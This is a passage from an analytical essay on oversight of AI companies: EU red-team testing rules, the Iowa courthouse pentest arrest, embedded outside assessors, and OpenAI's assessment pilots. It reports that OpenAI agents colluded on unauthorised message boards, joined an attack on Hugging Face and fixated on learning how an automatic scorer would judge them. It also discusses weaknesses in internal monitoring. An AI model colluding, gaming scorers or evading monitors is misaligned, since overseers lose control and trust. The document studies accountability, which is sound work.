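Some of the most detailed rules for such tests come from European finance. The European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a common method that public authorities can choose to adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on how financial firms withstand computer failures and attacks, requires many large firms to undergo a test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. The detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows the ECB's method closely.

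A public authority, which for the largest banks is the ECB, starts the process by notifying the firm. The authority appoints a test manager, who follows the test throughout but is not part of the control team.

| Step | Who prepares or does it | Who approves it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project plan | The firm | The authority | Up to 3 months from the notice |
| Scope | The control team | The firm's board and the authority | Up to 6 months from the notice |
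| Report on likely attackers | An outside intelligence company | The authority | Usually about 4 weeks |
| Test plan | The testers | The control team and the authority | About 2 to 3 weeks |
| Attack | The testers | All parties agree when it ends | At least 12 weeks |
| Replay | The testers and the defenders | No approval needed | Up to 10 weeks after the attack |

The firm proposes the scope, but it has to list all its critical or important functions, such as making payments, and give reasons for leaving any out. The ECB suggests testing no more than about ten functions. For each system in scope, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective that the testers try to reach. The firm can still leave out an awkward system, but only if the authority accepts its written reason.

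The control team can halt the test if it might damage something. It needs this power because the testers work on live systems that customers are using, although a firm could also use it to cut short an embarrassing test. If the firm isn't conducting the test in the right spirit, the test manager can declare the test invalid, and the firm then gets no certificate. Firms can't pass or fail, which gives them less reason to cheat. But the authority sees the weaknesses the testers find, so a firm may still care how it looks.

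### Who sits on the control team

According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the board should delegate the test to a control team lead, who needs direct access to senior managers and a mandate to take full control of the test. The lead picks the rest of the control team, subject to the test manager's approval. The team should be as small as possible, but its members need to know the firm's systems well. They must work separately from both the testers and the defenders.

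The ECB also recommends a senior executive for the team, such as the chief operating officer or the chief information security officer. The second choice seems awkward because the defenders often work for that officer, who would then be helping to run a secret test of their own department.

The control team has to find out what the defenders notice without telling them why. If the defenders detect the testers, the control team usually lets them respond, because the firm also wants to test their response. It steps in if they are about to shut down critical servers or call the police. If the control team tips off the defenders about the test, the authority can withhold the certificate.

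The ECB's estimates of weekly hours imply that the lead spends between 400 and 950 hours on one test. A company that gave the job to someone who already had a full-time post would probably get a badly managed test.

### Leg-ups for testers who are stuck

Testers have to obey the law and have less time than many real attackers, who may prepare for months. When testers get stuck, the control team can give them a leg-up, meaning information or access that lets them continue from the next stage. For example, testers who are still outside the internal network after four weeks might receive an ordinary employee's account.

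The testers agree on likely leg-ups with the control team beforehand. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), they write down what each one consists of, who will grant it and by when. The control team and the test manager must approve any leg-up that is not in the plan. The ECB advises against leg-ups that hand over the flag or switch off a security control. The testers also list every leg-up in their report, so that readers can tell how far the testers got without help.

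If no leg-up can keep the test going, the testers and defenders can work together for a limited period. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows this only as a last resort, when the control team proposes it and the test manager agrees.

Leg-ups solve much of the problem of dependence. Red teams need inside help, just as safety teams do, but they get it from people who are not under test. Unlike the supervisor in the model adapted from Tirole, a red team loses little by writing a harsh report, because it needs very little cooperation from the defenders during the attack.

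### Starting with credentials or without them

Testers can start with only what an outsider could discover (black-box testing), or with information from the firm and sometimes accounts on its systems (grey-box testing), depending on what they want to find out.

Suppose one attacker in ten gets into a bank's network, and half of those who get in can reach its payment system. A black-box test, which starts outside the network, would then have a 5% chance of reaching the payment system. It would probably fail at the first barrier, and the bank would learn nothing about the weak protection behind it. A test that starts with an employee's account would have an even chance of exposing that weakness, which matters if a criminal steals a password or an employee turns dishonest. But the bank wouldn't learn from this second test how hard it is to get in.

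Giving testers access also saves time. If they spend nine of their 12 weeks getting into the network, they have three left for the systems that matter most. If the control team gives them an account after two weeks, they have ten.

The ECB says experience shows that firms gain more from a test when they give the testers more relevant information. This is plausible, though it is a regulator's judgement rather than a measured result. The ECB sensibly limits the information to what a capable attacker with more time and fewer scruples could have obtained. Otherwise the testers might demonstrate a danger that the firm doesn't face.

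### When a firm can use its own staff as testers

DORA's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, permits internal testers on certain conditions so that firms can use their own staff's knowledge of their systems. A public authority must approve the testers. According to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*, it must also check that the firm has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in both the design and the execution of the test. The company that supplies the intelligence on likely attackers must always be external to the firm.

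According to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, a firm that uses internal testers must hire outside ones every three tests, while the most significant banks must always use outsiders. The European Commission counts a mixed team as internal, so a firm can't satisfy the rule by adding a consultant to its own team. Even so, a firm that runs one test every three years could go nine years between tests by outside teams.

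Internal testers must have worked for the firm, or for a company in its group that provides its computer services, for the previous 12 months. This is compatible with the IIA's 12-month rule for internal auditors, though it sounds like the opposite, because someone can know a bank well without having worked on its defences. The ECB also requires the firm to declare that its testers don't belong to the incident response team and wouldn't help the defenders during an incident.

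The ECB is wary of internal testers even under these conditions, and reserves them for exceptional circumstances. Internal testers know which attacks the firm can detect, so they can't easily play an outside attacker, and the ECB thinks they may be less transparent. It recommends that at least one experienced outsider join them to manage the testing.

### How the testers replay the attack with the defenders

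When the attack is over, the control team lead tells the defenders about it. The testers have four weeks to write their report, which goes to the defenders and the test manager. The defenders then write their own report, matching each step of the attack to what they detected and to the relevant log entries. They also assess the testers' findings and recommendations. Finally, the two groups go through the attack together step by step and discuss what the testers could have done with more time.

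The defenders can correct the testers' mistakes and misunderstandings, but only after the testers have written up their findings. A safety team that needs engineers to explain a system hears the engineers' view before it has findings of its own.

The firm writes the final summary for the authority, so it could soften the result. But the test manager already has the testers' report and can compare the two. The firm must also submit a plan covering the cause of each weakness, the staff responsible for fixing it and the risk of leaving it alone.

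### The arrest of two testers in Iowa

This system depends on whether the people who authorise a test have the authority to do so. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse shortly after midnight on September 11 and set off an alarm. They followed procedure and waited for the police, according to Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020).

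Goodin (2026) reports in *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* that the testers showed the sheriff's deputies a letter of authorisation, which a deputy confirmed by phone with the state court system. The deputies were satisfied and stayed to chat. Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and said that the courthouse was under his jurisdiction and that he had not authorised a break-in. He had both men arrested for burglary, a felony, and they spent 20 hours in jail before being released on bail of $50,000 each.

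The sheriff had a point about the building, because Iowa's counties own and protect their courthouses and provide space in them for the state courts (Associated Press, 2019). The court system had ordered the test, but its information technology staff said they had wanted a test of electronic access to records, and thought the men had exceeded the contract. The rules of engagement explicitly allowed physical attacks on judicial branch buildings, according to Goodin. The testers, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that they had authorisation for physical tests at five locations.

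A law firm hired by the state courts found that the contract was ambiguous about entry after business hours. The firm thought the greatest mistake was failing to consider the counties, which provide the security. The state appeared to control security in courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but the lawyers could not tell whether its authority extended further. The Associated Press (2019) reported these findings on October 10, along with new rules from Iowa's chief justice, Mark Cady. He required a lawyer to review every testing contract, told officials to consult sheriffs, and banned physical break-ins and any entry outside business hours. Coalfire's testers had entered two other court buildings without anyone noticing, so the ban covered a kind of test that had just exposed a weakness.

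Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespassing and dropped them in January 2020. The two men sued the county and the sheriff for false arrest and defamation, among other things. In January 2026, days before the trial, Dallas County agreed to pay them $600,000. Their lawyer's announcement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), also states that they remain free to discuss the case. They say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but it did not resolve whether the state could authorise entry to a county-owned building.

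The testers had a signed contract and a letter, and they reached the right contacts in the middle of the night, but those contacts had no power over the sheriff. A control team that included someone from his office would probably have prevented the arrest. The EU's rules address a similar problem with suppliers by letting their staff join the control team. The ECB also recommends that firms write permission for tests into their contracts with suppliers.

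### What an AI safety team could borrow

An AI company's board could give its safety team a standing authorisation. Once a year, the board would approve a list of systems, the methods allowed on them and the people who can start a test. The team would then not need a new decision for each model. The list should also record who else has authority over each system. If a model runs on a cloud provider's machines, for example, the board's permission may not be enough without the provider's agreement, just as the Iowa courts' letter was not enough on its own.

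The EU's process would be much too slow for AI companies without a shortcut like this. By the ECB's estimates, one test takes at least 60 weeks from notice to close. An AI company would release about four major models in that time.

The company could also appoint a control team from outside the reviewed team, perhaps with people from security and infrastructure. Before the review begins, the control team would arrange accounts, computing time and access to checkpoints, and check that everything works. Leg-ups with deadlines would be especially useful. If the researchers have not supplied a checkpoint by the fifth day, say, the control team would release one itself. A slow answer would then delay the safety team by a few days at most. This works only if the control team can get the checkpoint without the researchers, so it needs the cooperation of whoever guards the weights.

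Most reviews of a model don't need to be secret. A safety team wants to know what the model can do, and learns little about that by starting without credentials or hiding from the researchers. Secrecy is more useful for testing how people respond. A company might want to know whether the staff who watch an internal monitor pass on a serious alert at three in the morning, and the result would be misleading if they knew the alert was coming.

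Problems with a test's scope are harder to fix. Under the EU's rules, the tested organisation proposes the scope and a public authority approves it, but an AI company that adopted those rules voluntarily would have no public authority to approve its proposal. Its head of research could persuade the executives to leave out the newest model by arguing that it is changing too fast to test. The company could require a list of every model, including unreleased ones, with a written reason for each omission, and have the board's safety committee approve it. However, directors who want the model released may accept weak reasons.

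A control team also can't tell investigators what only the researchers have noticed. In the EU's tests, the defenders share what they know at the replay, after the attack is over. An AI safety team that waited that long to hear from the researchers might have to repeat much of its work. Researchers who discover that colleagues secretly tested them may also be less willing to talk next time.

Finally, a red team's access ends with the exercise. Training may continue after the testers leave, and engineers may change the safeguards around the model. A red team that finds the monitoring working in March can't tell whether someone will switch it off for a training run in April. An organisation that wants continuous review has to provide lasting access to its own staff or to outside assessors on site.

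## The case for outside assessors working inside the company

A company can also give lasting access to people it doesn't employ. Embedded assessors belong to an outside organisation but work in the company's offices and on its systems, under an access agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They could use internal models and monitoring systems, read incident reports and talk to engineers. A company that refused a request would have to give them a specific reason.

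### Why outsiders, and why on site

The main advantage of outside assessors is that they have no boss at the company. The head of research can't pass them over for promotion or merge their team into another division. A METR employee who writes a harsh report on an OpenAI model still works for METR. When OpenAI put its safety teams under its research organisation in July 2026, outside evaluators kept the leaders they had.

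Outsiders tested AI models before anyone proposed that they work inside the company, but mostly remotely and shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue aims of their own, thinks testing at that stage is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

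A misaligned model may do its worst damage while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, and on what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. An assessor has to examine the company to learn these things, because the model's answers can't reveal them.

Charnock and colleagues expect working on site to help assessors in several ways. A company can show someone a sensitive system more safely in a guarded room than over the internet. An assessor who notices something odd can go and ask about it. After an incident, assessors who already know the systems and have an agreement in place can start work at once.

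Other industries, including banking, meat production and nuclear power, already have inspectors on site. The American nuclear regulator stations resident inspectors at power plants, and its rules entitle them to the same access as regular employees. The rules also forbid the operator's staff to announce that an inspector has arrived.

Companies have some reason to hesitate, because assessors may come across trade secrets unrelated to their question, their findings may lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit, and engineers have to spend time helping them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies vet the assessors, supervise them, keep them physically apart from unrelated work and limit what they can take out of the building. These are ordinary precautions, but they make it harder to learn from casual conversation, which is one reason to come on site. An assessor who sits on a separate floor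 and meets engineers by appointment is unlikely to hear a passing remark about some runs that crashed.

### Depending on the next invitation

An embedded assessor has no boss at the company but needs the company to invite it back for the next model. In the condition adapted from Tirole's model, the assessor's *V* is the value of those later visits, which is large because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If one company stops inviting it, an assessor that divides its time equally among four loses a quarter of its work, while an assessor with a single host loses all of it.

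Refusing payment removes only some of a company's leverage over outside assessors. METR took no fee for its work on the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking none for its current work at OpenAI. OpenAI therefore can't threaten to withhold a fee, but it can still withhold the access both organisations wanted.

The company can also choose among assessors. If one organisation insists on reading the logs of every training run and another will settle for a sample, the company can sign its next agreement with the second without criticising the first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. An assessor who hopes for a job at the company also has much the same conflict of interest as an employee who hopes for promotion. The paper proposes a cooling-off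 period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.

Outside assessors have some protection that a safety team lacks. They can complain in public without risking being fired by the company, and their value depends mostly on a reputation for honesty. A company that drops a respected assessor straight after a harsh report will look as if it has something to hide. But it can keep the assessor and narrow the scope of the next assessment, which looks like ordinary planning.

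A nuclear plant's operator doesn't invite the resident inspectors and can't send them away. Illinois's SB 315 gives auditors only part of that independence, since AI developers must have one but can choose which.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its AI agents had done and why. (An agent is a model that carries out a task with software tools, and many copies may run at once.) Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI models that may not be trustworthy. Three investigators spent six days on site and returned twice.

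*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covered only the three subjects in its title, as they related to the attack. The assessors had agreed this scope with OpenAI. It excluded the subjects that customers and regulators would probably have asked about first: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

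OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. But OpenAI said at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, at least five weeks before that period, and that the compromise of its own systems had continued after July 13.

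The investigators also could not question the model that was mainly responsible, which OpenAI had not released. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. With access to the main model, they could have recreated a situation, changed one detail and seen whether the agent still behaved the same way. Instead, they had to infer its motives from what it had written in the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, so they would have struggled to check whether the records they received were complete.

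The amount of material was also a problem. Three people reading 1,300 transcripts in six eight-hour days would have had less than seven minutes for each. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and ran on a family of models that had been involved in the incident. Models in the same family might share blind spots, so the agents were an awkward choice, but people working alone would have had to leave most of the material unread.

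The investigators still learned that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, their most common motive was to learn how an automatic scorer would judge their work. They seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. If they had mainly wanted the answers to their test, protecting the answers better might have been enough, but their preoccupation with scores suggests a problem in how the company trains them.

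The outsiders' findings are hard to separate from OpenAI's own account, because OpenAI based its report partly on their work. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Their clearest contribution was to read the agents' reasoning and publish their own explanation of it, though OpenAI could redact the outsiders' report.

The inquiry could not establish how the agents developed the habit of using message boards, whether OpenAI's safeguards should have stopped the attack, or whether the planned repairs would prevent another. Even with six more days, three capable people might not have answered these questions, because the first required records from before July and the agreement excluded the other two.

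METR has called for independent investigators to lead incident investigations. The leader can change the scope as evidence comes in, and could, for example, have followed the message boards back to May. The United States investigates air accidents in roughly this way. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, leads the inquiry, while the airline and the manufacturer supply experts who know the aircraft. Those experts help establish the facts but do not write the analysis.

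The Board has legal powers that METR lacks, so an AI company would have to accept METR's lead voluntarily. The company and METR would be wise to settle the terms before anything goes wrong, because a company that negotiates the scope of an investigation in the weeks after an attack already has some idea of which questions would embarrass it.

### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic was the first to promise this, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing, employee-level access. He considered them key to verifying that AI developers follow their stated safety practices. On September 12, Sam Altman responded by pledging that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

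*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published more detail ten days later. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts, wrote that assessors should have enough access to challenge OpenAI's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. She wanted them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. They would check whether the evidence held up and whether staff had kept to the conditions. The company would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. It expected several assessors to divide the work by expertise, which already sounded more like a set of assignments than an employee's general access.

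OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord. On November 16, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the company presented these agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks they plausibly satisfy the Accord but clearly fall short of the pledge.

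Anthropic has less to show so far. One METR employee spent three weeks there in March 2026 assessing part of its monitoring of AI agents, months before Amodei's promise. METR has since used internal data from Anthropic for a report, published on November 5, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic has therefore let outsiders see sensitive material, and the November report raised public concern about the company's work, but neither project is the ongoing arrangement that Amodei promised. Anthropic does not appear to have published terms for one. OpenAI has exposed itself to more detailed criticism, partly because its assessors have published their terms.

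### What OpenAI's four pilots allow

The pilots differ considerably in what the assessors will examine and for whom.

| Assessor | Subject | Material open to the assessor | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, some researchers | Two public reports |
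| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | One report, covering released models only |

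Apollo has the largest announced team. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on related research, including a study of training meant to prevent such behaviour. That work gives Apollo useful knowledge of OpenAI's methods, but also creates a mild form of the self-review problem.

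METR seems to have the most freedom within its subject. Inside the chosen training run, it would set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it went. But OpenAI chose the run, and METR can't switch to another, even if the evidence points to one.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a role closer to consulting. Its results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Its help may still make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should hesitate to rely on its judgement of a company that might make another offer to buy it.

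Of the pilots whose length is known, Transluce's is the shortest, at six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for the computing time and provides devices and desks. It must approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Such screening is reasonable, but a company could also use it to keep out a reviewer it finds irritating. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

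OpenAI's general rules for the pilots also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods are especially useful here because assessors and AI companies recruit from the same small group of experts.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it starts with its contact at the company and can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings and can delay a release. An embedded assessor therefore has a formal way to appeal beyond the reviewed team, which many safety staff would like to have.

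The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but not wholly separate from the company. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page, only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. One of the two, Zico Kolter, became the committee's chair in 2024, so the committee may be more independent than the board as a whole. But most of the directors above it also have duties to the company, which is preparing to sell shares.

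### The right to publish the limits of an assessment

Apollo and Transluce negotiated the right to tell the public what they could not examine. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions, following a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

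The right to report refusals serves much the same purpose as an inspector general's duty to report them to Congress. Suppose an assessor asks for 20 checkpoints, receives five and finds nothing wrong. A report that mentions only the five will reassure readers more than it should. If it also mentions the other 15, readers can discount the result, and OpenAI has to consider how the refusal will look. The assessor can publish the number refused without further cooperation from the company.

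OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This protection is limited, because readers learn that evidence is missing but not what it would have shown. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI attests in writing that it is true.

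Transluce also accepted a more serious restriction, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Yet supporters of embedded assessment want outsiders on site largely because dangers can arise before release. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its users at OpenAI, it could tell the safety committee but could not publish the result. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep unreleased products confidential, but it could address much of that concern by letting assessors publish after a fixed delay.

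### Critics and defenders of the pilots

Much of the criticism concerns access to people. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees can tell the assessors what the assessors are missing. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

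Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. So an engineer without approval who was worried about a model would have to let the company know they were talking to an assessor. The Education Department's inspector general refused to let a department lawyer sit in on interviews because of a similar concern.

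Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face inquiry, and one of the three safety employees the company fired in October. He argued that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Transluce likewise says that its access in its own pilot is not comparable to an employee's.

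Korbak's distinction between having access and having a job seems the most important. An assessor with a specific job can check a specific claim, such as whether a test detects deception, but one who is free to look around may notice something that nobody is testing for. The pilots provide many checks of specific claims but fairly little of this open-ended review.

The case for the pilots is also reasonable. Mowshowitz points out that no one forced OpenAI to hold them, and he considers the partners credible and their investigations valuable. Ahmad says OpenAI is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A company spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to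 follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access.

Starting small makes sense for a company that has to protect its models from thieves and has never had outsiders work on its systems for months at a time. If Altman had promised a series of limited pilots in September, they would probably have had a warmer reception. But he promised something larger, at a time when the Hugging Face attack was damaging public trust in the company.

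Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed over the terms of the pilot. Apollo had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded assessment, but it had gone ahead. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

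OpenAI offered Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data, but the public wording leaves open who does the selecting. That could decide the assessment, because Apollo wants to test the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert human control. If Apollo sees a tenth of a model's training and finds no such encouragement, it could still be in the other nine tenths. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits on access might leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

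The episode supports both sides of the argument about the next invitation. Apollo accepted terms it considered inadequate, as one would expect of an organisation that needs access to do its work. But it criticised its host within three weeks of the announcement, with most of the pilot still to come. An OpenAI employee who did the same would have taken a much bigger risk.

### Levels of assurance

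Readers who learn that an independent organisation has assessed a model can't easily tell whether the assessors spent months in the training records or an afternoon viewing slides. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while those at the higher levels take less on trust and examine the whole organisation.

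Level 1 matches the best practice at the time, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. Level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues concede that Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible and call for research to make them so.

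OpenAI's pilots seem to fall somewhere between the first two levels. They give assessors more access to unreleased models and training records than most earlier outside testers had, but an assessor confined to one training run can't take a broad view of the company. A published level would discourage a company from narrowing an assessment. If OpenAI withheld records that Level 2 required, the assessor would have to give the work a lower rating, which outsiders could understand without studying the agreement.

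Brundage and colleagues would also have each finding lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, for example because the company has replaced its monitoring system. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, which would let the assessor test the replacement, and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

Someone would have to check that assessors award the levels honestly, since a lenient assessor could attract more invitations by rating thin work highly. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so an assessor that went easy on its host to get invited back would risk losing the right to assess any company. Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce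 helped to write the paper, and their organisations could gain work if companies follow its advice, but this part of the proposal would also put those organisations under supervision.

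## The case for limiting what investigators may see and share

AI companies sometimes have good reason to limit what an investigator can see. They hold secrets that thieves and rivals want, as well as private conversations that customers have entrusted to them, and an investigator with broad access could expose both. When OpenAI confines an assessor to one training run, the assessor may suspect evasion, but a security engineer there could defend the limit as ordinary care.

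### What companies could lose

Every new account gives attackers another password to steal, and assessors often work for small organisations. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive either time, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

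Suppose an attacker has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of taking over each assessor's account. Six assessors then add about 0.6 percentage points to the annual chance of a breach. If their accounts give access to the weights of a model worth $10 billion, the expected loss is about $60 million a year. If they give access only to logs whose theft would cost $50 million, it is about $300,000. The company can therefore reduce its expected loss much more by limiting what each account can access than by turning away one or two assessors.

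Published findings can also do harm. A rival could use them to train models faster. A company that already thinks AI is moving too fast can call that a danger to the public as well as a commercial loss. Reports on safeguards can also help attackers. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. Publishing the details before OpenAI repaired the weaknesses could have helped people evade the monitors.

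Logs of ordinary use contain customers' medical questions, legal troubles and unpublished code. A company can remove names, but the content of a conversation may still identify the customer.

Finally, a company can lose legal privilege, the rule that courts generally can't force it to reveal what it told its lawyers in confidence. In the United States, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to an outsider usually loses the protection against everyone. The federal appeals court that covers California applied this rule in 2012, in a dispute connected with the rights to Superman, even to documents given to prosecutors who had agreed to keep them confidential. A company that expects lawsuits after an incident therefore has good reason to keep its lawyers' analysis from an assessor. But privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts, so it is a reason to withhold a lawyer's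 memo about the logs but not the logs themselves.

### Need-to-know access

Under a need-to-know rule, even a trusted person gets information only if their current task requires it. The rule works well when someone can describe the task in advance. For example, an engineer repairing the billing system doesn't need the weights of an unreleased model.

Part of an investigator's job is to find out what is relevant. Suppose a model misbehaves in July because researchers changed its training in May. An investigator who has to justify each request will ask for July's logs, but will have no grounds to ask about a change nobody has mentioned. The company would already have to understand the fault to judge correctly what the investigator needs.

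The 9/11 Commission criticised need-to-know rules in American intelligence because they assume that someone can tell beforehand who will need the information. American agencies then shared more, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that a great many officials and soldiers could use. A company that reduces the risk of leaks usually increases the risk that investigators will lack information they need, and vice versa.

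A partial solution is to let investigators see a catalogue of every record, with its date, owner and subject, and apply need-to-know only to the contents. The investigator in the example would see that someone had changed the training in May and could ask why. The catalogue would still reveal some secrets, but far fewer than the records would.

### METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

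A company can also let investigators see much more than they may publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. In October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

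METR was by then well into an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

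According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, figures for computing power and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

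Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can follow part of the reasoning, an analysis of benchmark scores that put the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one.

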